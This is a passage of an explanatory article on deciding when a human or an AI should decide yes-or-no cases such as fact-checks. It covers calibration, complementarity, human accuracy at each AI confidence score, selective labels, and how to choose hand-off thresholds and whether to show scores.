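# When to hand a decision from an AI to a person: human accuracy at each level of AI confidence and the choice of thresholds

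## Which cases should the AI decide, and which should a person decide?

In human-AI decision-making, people and an AI share a stream of decisions. In the simplest kind, every case is a yes-or-no question with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture or whether a statement is true. The AI estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Whoever runs the system must then choose which cases the AI decides alone, which go to a person, and how much of the AI's output that person sees.

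Fact-checking is a useful example of how AI and people can divide work. It is slow and hard to scale, and Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) report in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* that fact-checking organisations increasingly use generative AI to support it. On the social network X, AI programs already draft corrective notes for posts, but a note appears only after enough human raters with differing viewpoints agree that it is fair and accurate (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

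In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had an AI estimate the probability that each of a set of short factual statements based on Wikipedia was true. The correct verdict on each statement was already known. Participants saw the statement, the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and gave their own answer on a slider. The designer of such a system can send a statement to a person or let the AI's answer stand. For statements sent to people, the designer can show the exact probability, a rough label such as "likely true", or nothing about the individual statement.

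The AI assessment, θ, is the AI's own probability that the right answer is yes. The shown score, x, is the probability that the person sees. They are often the same number, but they differ when the designer shows only a label, such as "likely true". In that case, x is the average θ of all the statements with that label.

### Calibration, and how often the AI is right

An AI is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true. For example, 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Raw AI scores are often not calibrated, but anyone with past cases whose answers are known can correct the scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

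Suppose a calibrated AI has assessed 400 statements, with these (invented) results:

| AI assessment | Statements | True | False | Likelier answer | Correct if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | true | 90 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 30 | true | 70 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | either | 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | false | 80 |

A calibrated AI's likelier answer is "true" when its assessment x is above one half, and this is correct in a share x of cases; below one half, the likelier answer is "false", which is correct in a share 1 − x. The AI-alone accuracy at x is therefore max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of the two. Plotted against x, it forms a V, with a value of 1 at both ends and one half in the middle. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) defines overall accuracy as the average of this quantity over all cases. For the 400 statements,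 that is 290 correct, or 72.5%.

Calibration alone is not enough to make an AI's assessments useful. About 65.4% of the statements in the fact-checking database are true, so an AI that answered 0.654 every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell true statements from false ones. A better AI gives assessments closer to 0 and 1 while staying calibrated.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and a person may be able to split a group using private information, meaning knowledge about a case that the AI assessment does not already contain. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 100 statements a 0.7 probability of being true, and 70 of them are true. A person runs a quick web search on each statement and finds a contradicting source for 24 of the 30 false ones and, misleadingly, for 6 of the 70 true ones. If the person answers "false" whenever a contradiction turns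 up and "true" otherwise, they are right 24 + 64 = 88 times. Copying the AI, which means answering "true" every time, would make them right 70 times.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures an AI's value as an assistant as the best result attainable with both the AI's information and the person's knowledge, minus the best result attainable with the person's knowledge alone. By this measure, even a very accurate AI can be worth almost nothing to someone who already has the same information.

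### How two imperfect judges can help each other

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. A team that is more accurate than the person but less accurate than the AI does not meet this standard. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) was an early experimental paper that tested human-AI teams for complementarity.

Average accuracy does not settle whether complementarity is possible. Imagine a person and an AI who each judge the same 100 statements and each get 70 right:

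| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 50 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 10 |

They disagree on 40 statements, and on every one of those somebody has the right answer. A referee who always sided with the right party would score 90. Now keep both at 70 but let them fail on the same statements, so that the four cells read 70, 0, 0 and 30. They never disagree, the referee has nothing to do, and the pair scores 70. (Talking it over might in principle lead them to overturn a verdict they share, but no procedure that only chooses between their two answers can do that.)

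Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give an example of 25 decisions in which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong. Both are wrong on only 5, so assigning each of the others to whichever would get it right would cut the errors from 13, with the AI alone, to 5. The paper explains that the two can err on different cases because one has information the other lacks, or because they process the same information differently.

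Real referees make mistakes. If a coin toss settled the 40 disagreements in the table, the expected score would be 70, the same as for the person or the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the conditions for a team to do better than both, assuming that whenever the two agree, their shared answer stands. The team beats the AI if the person is right more often than wrong in the cases where the person's answer overrides the AI's, because each good override adds one correct answer to the AI's total and each bad one removes one. The team beats the person if the AI is right more often than wrong in the cases where its answer prevails. Complementarity requires both conditions. It is hard to tell good overrides from bad ones in advance.

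Even when a person and an AI are both calibrated, following whichever is more confident can do worse than following either one alone. In another invented case, a person and an AI judge 120 statements, and each gives every statement either 0.9 or 0.4.

- On 90 statements both give 0.9, and all 90 are true.
- On 10 the AI gives 0.9 and the person 0.4, and all 10 are false.
- On another 10 the person gives 0.9 and the AI 0.4, and all 10 are false.
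- On the last 10 both give 0.4, and 8 are true.

Each party is calibrated. Of the 100 statements it gives a probability of 0.9, 90 are true, and of the 20 it gives 0.4, 8 are true. Each alone judges 102 of the 120 statements correctly, or 85%. Following the more confident party gives the wrong answer on all 20 disagreements and gets 92 right, or about 77%. In this setting the doubter is right whenever the two disagree, but that could not be learned from either party's track record alone.

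Peng and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties. The only rules that avoid this always follow the same party, except possibly when a party is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The theorem shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee success, not that collaboration fails in practice. To choose a reliable rule, a designer also needs evidence about how the two parties' judgements relate to each other and to the right answers.

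### Overtrust and undertrust

A person who makes the final decision may rely on the AI too much or too little. These errors are called overtrust and undertrust, terms that come from research on attitudes to machines. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines overtrust as confidence that a system does not warrant, and undertrust as rejection of a reliable system. For decisions, overtrust means giving the AI's assessment more weight than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust means giving it less.

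"Warrants" needs a yardstick, and the yardstick is a person who combines both sources correctly. Suppose the score is 0.8, so the odds that the statement is true are 4 to 1. The person then finds an article of a kind that turns up three times as often for false statements as for true ones. If the article and the AI assessment are independent once the truth is fixed, the correct step is to divide the odds by three:

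odds after the article = x/(1 − x) × 1/3 = 4/3, a probability of about 0.57.

The right answer to give is still "true". A person who undertrusts the AI, treating its 0.8 as 0.6, starts from odds of 1.5, ends at odds of 0.5, and answers "false". Overtrust causes errors when the contrary evidence is strong. If the article is eight times as common for false statements, the correct odds fall to 0.5 and the answer should be "false", but a person who treats the AI's 0.8 as 0.95 ends at a probability of about 0.70 and answers "true".

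Dividing the odds like this is correct only if the two sources are independent in the sense just given. If the AI has in effect already taken the article into account, a person who divides by the full three counts the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues build their model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect.

Much of the experimental literature uses a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes over-reliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting advice that is right. Such cases are easy to count, but counting them this way means judging a decision by its outcome. If a person sees ten statements with a score of 0.9 and knows nothing else about them, the best policy is to accept the AI's answer on all ten, and on average one will be wrong. Under the simpler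 definition, accepting that answer counts as over-reliance, even though a perfect reasoner with the same information would also have accepted it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses teams that do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This result suggests that the person used the AI too little, but researchers who apply the outcome-based count find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that the person used it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's and the AI's recommendations. A person over-relies on the AI if they side with it more often than that decision-maker would when the two recommendations differ. Guo and colleagues treat siding with the AI about as often as one should, but on the wrong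 cases, as a separate failure.

Seeing the AI's score would never make a person who weighed everything correctly less accurate, because they could ignore it. They would also be at least as accurate as the AI alone at every score, because they could copy its answer. If everyone were like this, a designer could not improve accuracy by taking cases away from people. So when people's accuracy at some score x falls below the AI's accuracy, max{x, 1 − x}, they are weighing something wrongly there, and the designer has a reason to consider letting the AI decide those cases.

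### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Participants in the fact-checking experiment who saw the AI's probability classified 73.5% of statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that they would have scored 73.3% if they had copied the AI every time. Based on those two numbers alone, it hardly matters who decides, and a manager might reasonably choose whichever is cheaper.

But they tied only because two differences happened to cancel out: the participants did better than the AI on statements about which it was uncertain, and worse on those about which it was confident. Suppose, for example, that the AI gives 100 statements a confidence score of 0.5 and another 100 a score of 0.9, and gets 50 and 90 right, or 140 of 200. Suppose people who see the scores get 60 and 80 right, also 140. If people decide the uncertain statements and the AI decides the ones it is confident about,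 the total rises to 150. With the opposite assignment, it falls to 130. The separate averages for people and the AI are 70% in either case, so a designer can't use them to choose between the assignments. Meta-analyses of human-AI teams have the same limitation because they pool averages of this kind.

The calculation assumes that people would still get 60 right if they received only the uncertain statements. They might work harder if every case were difficult, or they might get tired, and only data on their behaviour can show whether their accuracy would change.

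The designer therefore needs to know accuracy at each AI score. The human accuracy curve, V(x), is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing the score x. Comparing it with the AI's V-shaped line shows where people are more or less accurate than the AI. A hand-off threshold is a score at which the decision switches between the AI and a person. In the simplest situation, where people see the score itself, the thresholds lie where the two lines cross.

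### Four policies

Designers have four main policies to choose from.

- Full review with the score shown: a person decides every case and sees the AI assessment.
- Full review with a hidden or coarse score: a person decides every case but learns only the average rate of yes among the cases received (hidden), or only which of a few bands the AI assessment falls in (coarse).
- Selective automation: the AI decides the cases on which it is confident, and people decide the rest.
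- Separate judgements combined by a rule: the person judges the case without seeing the AI assessment, and a fixed formula turns the two judgements into a decision.

Selective automation leaves one choice open, because the people who receive the remaining cases can work with the score or without it.

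## Estimating how often people are right at each level of AI confidence

Write ω for the right answer to a case (1 for yes, 0 for no) and a for the person's decision. The human accuracy curve is

V(x) = Pr(a = ω | the person sees the score x),

where x is a calibrated score. The definition leaves out how the person reaches the decision. Someone who searches for ten minutes and someone who glances at the score and guesses can have the same V(x), and a designer who only wants to know who should decide a case need not tell them apart. The price is that V describes particular people doing a particular task. If the pay, the time limit or the search tools change, the curve may move. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that x is the only part of the AI's message that matters: a person who sees 0.7 does equally well whether every case behind that number has an assessment of 0.7 or half have 0.5 and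 half 0.9. (Their second experiment tested this, and it held up well but not perfectly.)

### From raw scores to a curve

To get the AI's raw scores, Agarwal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "True or False:" followed by a statement, and collected the probabilities of the 20 most likely next words. The raw score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the raw score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Recalibrating the raw scores in 200 bins then gives the AI assessment. With 41,969 statements, each bin holds about 210 on average. A designer with only 1,000 labelled cases would have five per bin and should use far fewer bins, because a share computed from five cases is mostly noise.

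People then judge cases while seeing the calibrated score. In the experiment, any probability above 0.5 on the slider counted as "true". Each judgement gives two numbers: the score xᵢ that the person saw, and cᵢ, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The next step is a local linear regression of c on x. To estimate V at some score x₀, fit a straight line to the judgements near x₀, with more weight on the closer ones, and read off the height of the line at x₀. In symbols, choose α and β to minimise

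Σᵢ K((xᵢ − x₀)/h) · (cᵢ − α − β(xᵢ − x₀))²

and take α as the estimate of V(x₀). K is a weighting function that falls with distance, and h, the bandwidth, sets how far away a judgement can be and still count. Repeating this for every x₀ traces out the curve.

Fitting a line to the nearby judgements is better than averaging them because an average is biased where the curve slopes, especially at its ends. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 0.80 at a score of 0.9 to 0.90 at a score of 1. The average of the judgements in that range is about 0.85, which is 5 points too low as an estimate of V(1), while a line fitted to the same judgements reaches 0.90. Confident cases are the natural candidates for automation, so a bias there could change whether the AI or a person decides them.

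The bandwidth h should be large enough to smooth out chance variation but small enough to keep real bends in the curve. Agarwal and colleagues chose theirs by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate h, they dropped one judgement, fitted the curve to all the others, and squared the error in predicting the dropped judgement. They repeated this for every judgement and used the h with the smallest average squared error. This method can select an h that is too small when many people judge the same case. If the case is unusually hard, other people's mistakes on it stay in the data and help predict the dropped judgement, which favours a smaller h. Dropping all the judgements of a case together avoids this.

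The last step is to add confidence bands to the curve. One person's judgements tend to be similar, as do different people's judgements of the same case, so treating them all as independent makes the curve look more certain than it is. Agarwal and colleagues used a bootstrap that allows for both kinds of clustering. A simpler version, which allows for clustering by person only, draws people at random with replacement, keeps each person's answers together and refits the curve. The spread of the refitted curves over many rounds measures the uncertainty.

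Their band is also uniform, meaning that it contains the entire curve 95% of the time. With separate 95% intervals at 21 scores, at least one would miss about 66% of the time if their errors were independent (1 − 0.95²¹). A designer looking for where people's accuracy crosses the AI's needs the wider, uniform band, because the search covers the whole curve.

### How many judgements it takes

For a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points at a single score, the number of judgements n must satisfy 1.96 × √(V(1 − V)/n) = 0.02. If accuracy there is about 63%,

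n = 1.96² × 0.63 × 0.37 / 0.02² ≈ 2,240.

Plus or minus 1 point would take four times as many, or about 9,000.

These figures assume independent judgements. If each person contributes m of them, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The fact-checking experiment gives a rough idea of its size. The standard error of average accuracy in the first stage was 0.3 points, whereas 45,030 independent judgements would have given 0.21. Squaring the ratio gives a factor of about 2.1, which at 30 judgements per person corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04. (The published standard error is rounded, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8.)

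A company with similar staff needs about 4,700 judgements, from nearly 160 people, if each person judges 30 cases near the same score. If each person judges only three such cases, the company needs about 2,400 judgements, but from 800 people.

Clustering by case mattered little in this experiment because the 45,030 judgements covered 41,969 statements, an average of about 1.07 per statement. It would matter a great deal in a hospital study where 50 doctors all read the same 100 scans.

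A designer doesn't need 2,240 judgements at every possible score, because the regression also uses judgements at neighbouring scores. In their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) proposed having 1,500 people judge 30 statements each. They expected a standard error of at most 2 percentage points in each of 21 equally wide score bins, or an interval of about plus or minus 4 points. At 63% accuracy, that requires about 580 independent judgements per bin. An even spread would have put more than 2,100 in each bin, but GPT-4o seldom gave low scores, so the low-score bins had far fewer. Oversampling low-scored statements would have helped without changing calibration at each score, though people might have noticed that they were seeing more false statements than usual.

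### The first stage of the fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues ran the first stage in July 2024 on Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants. They aimed for a sample that matched US adults on sex, age and ethnicity. Of the 1,536 people who began, 1,501 finished, and each judged five practice statements and then 30 randomly drawn ones. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had assessed the statements without internet access. Participants read in the instructions that the AI was calibrated and what share of the statements in the database were true, and they took a short quiz to check that they had understood.

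Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. This rewarded honest reporting because they could not expect to earn more by exaggerating their confidence. After judging each statement, they saw the right answer, which working fact-checkers rarely do. They spent an average of 47 seconds per statement and reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements.

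The statements came from FEVEROUS, a research database of claims that annotators wrote from passages and tables in Wikipedia. Agarwal and colleagues began with 78,982 claims and removed those that the evidence could not settle, those with spelling or grammar errors, and those of poor quality, such as claims about a living person's age. Spelling and grammar errors accounted for by far the largest cut. The curve therefore describes tidy, politically neutral statements rather than the kind of rumour that newsrooms have to check.

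Although participants and the AI were almost equally accurate overall, the estimated curve has a quite different shape from the AI's V-shaped line. Agarwal and colleagues report its height at several scores:

| Shown score x | People, V(x) | AI alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −3 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | +12 |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | +7 |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | +2 |
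| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2 |

A score of 0.5 favours neither answer, so the 62% accuracy at that score reflects participants' own knowledge and searching. Participants were less accurate than the AI alone when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

The curve is also roughly convex (bowl-shaped), which matters for how much of the score to show. A formal test gave no evidence of a departure from convexity (p = 0.96), though it could have missed small departures.

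Participants in any online experiment of this kind may consult an AI of their own, in which case V would measure a person combined with a second, unknown AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys from about the same time in which most Prolific users said they had never used AI on the platform. Anyone repeating the experiment now would need to check this again.

### Accuracy with the score shown and with the score hidden

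The AI has an assessment θ of every case, whether or not anyone sees it. A researcher can therefore hide the score, let people decide, and then plot their accuracy against θ. This hidden-score curve, H(θ), is easy to confuse with V(x), because both plot human accuracy against the AI's confidence. If a log records θ but not what was on the screen, someone using it cannot know which curve they are plotting.

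They can differ a lot. In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues had participants judge some statements knowing only that about 65% of the statements in the database were true. People in that position have reason to lean towards "true" whenever they are unsure. If they get a share t of the true statements right and a share f of the false ones, and neither share depends on θ, then

H(θ) = θt + (1 − θ)f,

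which is a straight line. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.5, they are right on 74% of the statements at θ = 0.8 and on only 56% at θ = 0.2, because the lean towards "true" hurts when most statements are false. Showing them the 0.2 would turn the lean around.

The data fit this account. Agarwal and colleagues divided the statements into three bands with average assessments of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81. With the score hidden, people judged 61%, 64% and 74% of the statements correctly. When they saw the band's average, their accuracy was 73% in the lowest band and 78% in the highest, close to the 73% and 79% predicted by V, which had been estimated in the first stage. A forecast based on the hidden-score curve would have been 12 points too low in the lowest band.

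The two curves should roughly meet at θ = 0.654, the overall share of true statements, because at that point a person gets the same number whether from the AI or from the instructions.

H(θ) is still useful because, averaged over all cases, it gives people's accuracy when they decide everything without the score. It also shows whether people find the AI's confident cases easier, which would bend H away from a straight line. Agarwal and colleagues found a slight bend of that kind. V(x) can't supply this information. V(0.9), for example, is a poor guide to how accurate the same people would be on the same cases if the AI were unavailable.

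But H(θ) can predict accuracy poorly even when the score stays hidden, if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the AI labels every statement with an assessment above 0.58 as true, and people judge the rest without seeing scores. Averaging H over the remaining statements predicts an accuracy of 61.2%. Agarwal and colleagues read V at the average assessment of those statements and get 65.3%. The forecasts differ because V accounts for people knowing that the easy "true" cases have been removed. If people weren't told and didn't notice, H would predict their accuracy better.

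### Differences between people

A single curve averages over careful and careless participants. Agarwal and colleagues divided the participants in four ways: by score on the comprehension quiz, by performance relative to the AI, by use of outside sources, and by overconfidence. For all but the quiz, they sorted people using the first half of their statements and estimated the curves on the second half. If they had used the same statements for both, lucky participants would have counted as skilled, and that alone would have made the curves differ.

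Under selective automation with the score shown and the same thresholds for everyone, predicted accuracy was 76.5% for the better performers and 74.0% for the others. Giving each group its own thresholds raised those figures to 76.8% and 74.3%. No group in any of the four divisions gained more than 0.3 points under this policy. These gains are probably overestimates, because Agarwal and colleagues chose each group's thresholds and predicted its accuracy from the same estimated curve.

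Tailoring thresholds to each group gains so little because people and the AI are about equally accurate near a threshold. Suppose everyone's cases go to the AI above 0.69, but one group would do better than the AI up to 0.74. If the group's advantage shrinks from 3 points at 0.69 to nothing at 0.74, it averages 1.5 points. If 8% of all cases lie in that range, using the common threshold lowers overall accuracy by 0.12 points. This argument holds only for groups with fairly similar curves, so it would not cover a clinic where specialists beat the AI at every score and trainees never do.

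### Using records that already exist

A company that already shows its staff calibrated scores may be able to estimate V(x) from its logs without an experiment. For every case it needs the score the person saw, the person's decision and the right answer. The right answer is usually the hardest to get, because in many jobs the decision determines whether anyone learns it. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. This is the selective-labels problem, named after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, credit and content moderation.

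D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the AI advised against a loan that the loan officers had made, the company could easily check the advice because it knew whether the borrower repaid. It could not check the AI's advice to make loans that the officers had refused, because there was no repayment record for those applicants.

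To see what this does to an estimate of V, take 100 invented loan applications with a calibrated score of 0.7, meaning that 70 of the applicants would repay:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve | 64 | 16 |
| Officers refuse | 6 | 14 |

The officers are right 64 + 14 = 78 times, so V(0.7) is 0.78. The AI alone, which would approve everyone, is right 70 times. But the company can't see how the bottom row divides, so it knows only that the officers were right between 64 and 84 times. If it assumes that the refused applicants would have repaid at the same 80% rate as the approved ones, it counts only four correct refusals and estimates V at 0.68. It also recalibrates the AI's score from 0.7 to 0.8, since 80% of the loans on record were repaid. The AI now appears to be right 80 times and the officers 68, so the company gives these cases to the AI even though the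 officers are more accurate.

The problem arises because the officers had private information, which made their refusals better than chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming that, among cases that look alike on record, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome is. If the decision-maker knew more than the record contains, the paper's method yields only a range for some measures. This assumption is especially hard to justify when estimating V, because people's unrecorded knowledge is a main reason for consulting them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even without private information. For example, if officers refuse every applicant of a certain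 kind, the records contain no repayment history for that kind.

Differences between decision-makers can partly solve this problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which starts from the cases that the most lenient judges released, where the outcomes are known. An algorithm picks the riskiest of these to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many of the people the algorithm would release go on to fail with how many of those the stricter judge released do. The method does not require guessing the outcomes of people the lenient judges detained, but it needs judges who vary in leniency and receive similar cases.

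A randomised trial gets further. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random subset of cases. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended. Nobody can count the needless bail demands directly. They equal the number of harmless defendants minus the number of harmless defendants released, and randomisation makes the total number of harmless defendants about the same in both groups. When one group's errors are subtracted from the other's, that unknown total drops out:

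difference in errors = difference in released defendants who offend − difference in released defendants who do not.

Suppose that, per 100 hearings, judges with the assessment release 12 people who offend and 58 who do not, and judges without it release 11 and 54. The assessment then adds 1 error and prevents 4, so the number of errors changes by 1 − 4 = −3. (In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.) At each level of the AI's score, the same subtraction gives V(x) − H(x), the effect of showing the score. We can still only put bounds on V(x) itself and on any comparison with the AI alone.

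Labels can also be wrong. If a random share e of them is wrong, a person with true accuracy V appears to have an accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)V. With 6% of labels wrong, a person who is right 95% of the time appears to be right about 90% of the time. The same formula applies to the AI's accuracy, so random errors don't change the confidence level at which the person and the AI are equally accurate. Errors that favour one side are a bigger problem. If the staff who set the labels had seen the AI's score, the AI will look more accurate than it is.

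Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 of their statements, disagreed with the label on three and found three more that the evidence could not settle. They also examined 20 statements on which a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the database, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Measuring a strong AI may therefore require more accurate labels than measuring a weak one.

Finally, an earlier hand-off policy limits what the records cover. If people have only received cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, the logs contain no data for estimating V(0.9), and extending the curve that far is guesswork. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) applies regression discontinuity to records in which people decided the cases on one side of a cutoff and the AI decided those on the other. Cases just either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy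 there measures the effect of handing the decision to a person. The method assumes that neither people's accuracy nor the AI's would change abruptly at the cutoff anyway, and the result applies only to cases near it. To estimate the rest of the curve, the company has to send people a random sample of the cases it now automates. If it automates 100,000 cases a month, a 2% sample provides 2,000 judgements.

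## Turning the accuracy curve into hand-off thresholds

If accuracy is all that matters and people see the exact score, each case should go to whoever is more likely to get it right. For a case with AI assessment x:

- if V(x) > max{x, 1 − x}, give the case to a person;
- otherwise, automate the likelier answer.

In the fact-checking data, this rule gives two hand-off thresholds. If people were more accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, there would be no thresholds, and people should decide every case.

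### A worked example

Suppose the AI gives assessments of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, and people who see these scores have the following (invented) accuracy:

| AI assessment | People, V(x) | AI alone | Gain from using a person | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | AI |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 | AI |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | +0.12 | person |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.70 | +0.02 | person |
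| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.06 | AI |

If V runs in straight lines between these points, it crosses the AI's line at about 0.33 and at 0.75, so those are the thresholds.

We compare whole policies by averaging over all cases, and E denotes this average in the formulas below. When people don't see the scores, the formula for selective automation needs two more quantities: P, the share of cases that people receive, and m, the average AI assessment of those cases. The formulas follow Agarwal and colleagues.

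| Policy | Expected accuracy | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | E[max{θ, 1 − θ}] | 74.0% |
| Full review, score shown | E[V(θ)] | 73.2% |
| Full review, score hidden | V(E[θ]) | 62.0% |
| Selective automation, score shown | E[max{V(θ), θ, 1 − θ}] | 76.8% |
| Selective automation, score hidden | P × V(m) + (1 − P) × AI-alone accuracy on the rest | 76.8% |

Under full review with the score hidden, people know only that half of all cases are "yes". They are then as accurate on every case as someone who sees a score of 0.5, which is 62%. (This relies on the assumption that only the number matters, not what lies behind it.)

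Selective automation with the score hidden requires comparing different sets of groups to hand off, because adding one group changes what people know about all the others. If people receive the 0.5 and 0.7 groups, the average score is 0.6, they are right on 67% of those cases (V(0.6) = 0.67), and total accuracy is 76.8%. If they also receive the 0.3 group, the average score drops to 0.5, they are right on only 62% of cases across all three groups, and total accuracy falls to 73.2%.

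### Convexity, and when to show the exact score

Hiding the score costs 11 points under full review and nothing under selective automation. The reason is the shape of V.

A curve is convex if it never bends downwards. Picture a chain hanging between two posts. If you stretch a string between any two points on the chain, the string never passes below the chain. In symbols, for any scores a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

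V(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λV(a) + (1 − λ)V(b).

The right-hand side is people's accuracy when they see the exact scores, and the left-hand side is their accuracy when they see only the average. Suppose there are equal numbers of cases at 0.3 and 0.7. People who see the exact scores are right 68% of the time at 0.3 and 72% at 0.7. Their average of 70% is the midpoint of the straight line joining those two points on V. People who see 0.5 for every case are right 62% of the time, which is the height of V at 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7, however, V is itself a straight line, so hiding the exact scores does not lower accuracy when people receive only cases in that range.

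Every way of withholding part of the score is pooling of this kind. A pooled score is the average of the assessments behind it, so pooling keeps the overall average the same and moves the shown scores closer together. If V is convex, pooling can never raise accuracy, so people should see the exact score for every case they decide. This also holds when the designer can automate, because accuracy is then the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x, and the largest of convex curves is convex.

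In theory, the curve of human accuracy against the AI's score should be convex if people weigh evidence correctly, work equally hard at every score, and have evidence that is independent of the AI's once the truth is fixed. As with the hidden-score curve, the accuracy of any fixed way of answering, such as "say true unless a search turns up a contradiction", is a straight line when plotted against the score. Someone who uses the best way of answering at each score is always on the highest of these lines, so their accuracy curve can only bend upwards.

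But people may not work equally hard at every score. Suppose there are 100 statements at 0.6 and 100 at 0.8. At 0.6, people search the web and get 74 right. At 0.8, they copy the AI without searching and get 80 right, for a total of 154. If they saw 0.7 for all 200 statements, they might search every time and get 156 right (78%). Automating the 0.8 group would still give 154, since the AI also gets 80 of those right. Pooling helps here because V bends downwards between 0.6 and 0.8.

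Agarwal and colleagues describe two cases in which pooling could be best. If the AI's confidence strongly reduces people's effort, the designer may want to pool moderate scores and show extreme ones. If people undertrust the AI most when it is very confident, the designer may do better to show moderate scores and pool the high scores together and the low scores together.

The designer's aim also affects the shape of the curve. Using the same fact-checking data, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants agreed with the AI, rather than how often they were right, and that curve is not convex. A designer who cared only about agreement, and could not automate, would do best with one message for assessments up to about 0.52 and another for those above.

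Their convexity test measures the distance between the estimated accuracy curve and the nearest convex curve, then uses bootstrap samples to estimate how large that distance would be by chance if the true curve were convex. In that case, a distance at least as large as the observed one would occur about 96% of the time (p = 0.96). This does not mean that V has a 96% probability of being convex, but small departures from convexity would do little harm. If the true curve is always within half a point of some convex curve, pooling can raise accuracy by at most one point, because V can be at most half a point above the convex curve at the pooled score and half a point below it at the exact scores.

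### The thresholds predicted for fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues applied these formulas to the curve from the first stage of their experiment and obtained the following predictions, which they then tested in a second stage:

| Policy | Assessments that people decide | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | none | 73.3% |
| Full review, score shown | all | 73.5% |
| Full review, three bands | all | 73.2% |
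| Full review, score hidden | all | 67.3% |
| Selective automation, score shown | 0.33 to 0.69 | 75.1% |
| Selective automation, score hidden | about 0.40 to 0.67 | 74.8% |

The figure for full review with the score shown is the first-stage average. For the three bands, they multiplied each band's share of statements by V at the band's average assessment and added the results. The cut-offs that gave the highest total were 0.40 and 0.68.

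With selective automation, people decide statements from a narrower range of AI scores when they can't see the scores, mostly because the lower threshold rises. For example, when people see a score of 0.33, they are right about 67% of the time, the same as the AI. If the designer adds that statement to a pool with hidden scores, people know only that 57% of the pool is true, and their accuracy on the pool is about 64%, so the AI should decide the statement.

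Adding it would also lower the pool's average, and since V slopes upwards at 0.57, this would make people less accurate on the whole pool. At the upper threshold, adding a statement at 0.68 raises the average instead, which partly makes up for people's lower accuracy on the statement itself, so the upper threshold hardly moves.

A little calculus combines the two effects. If a designer adds a few cases with assessment θ to a pool with average m, the number of correct human decisions rises, per added case, by

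V(m) + V′(m)(θ − m),

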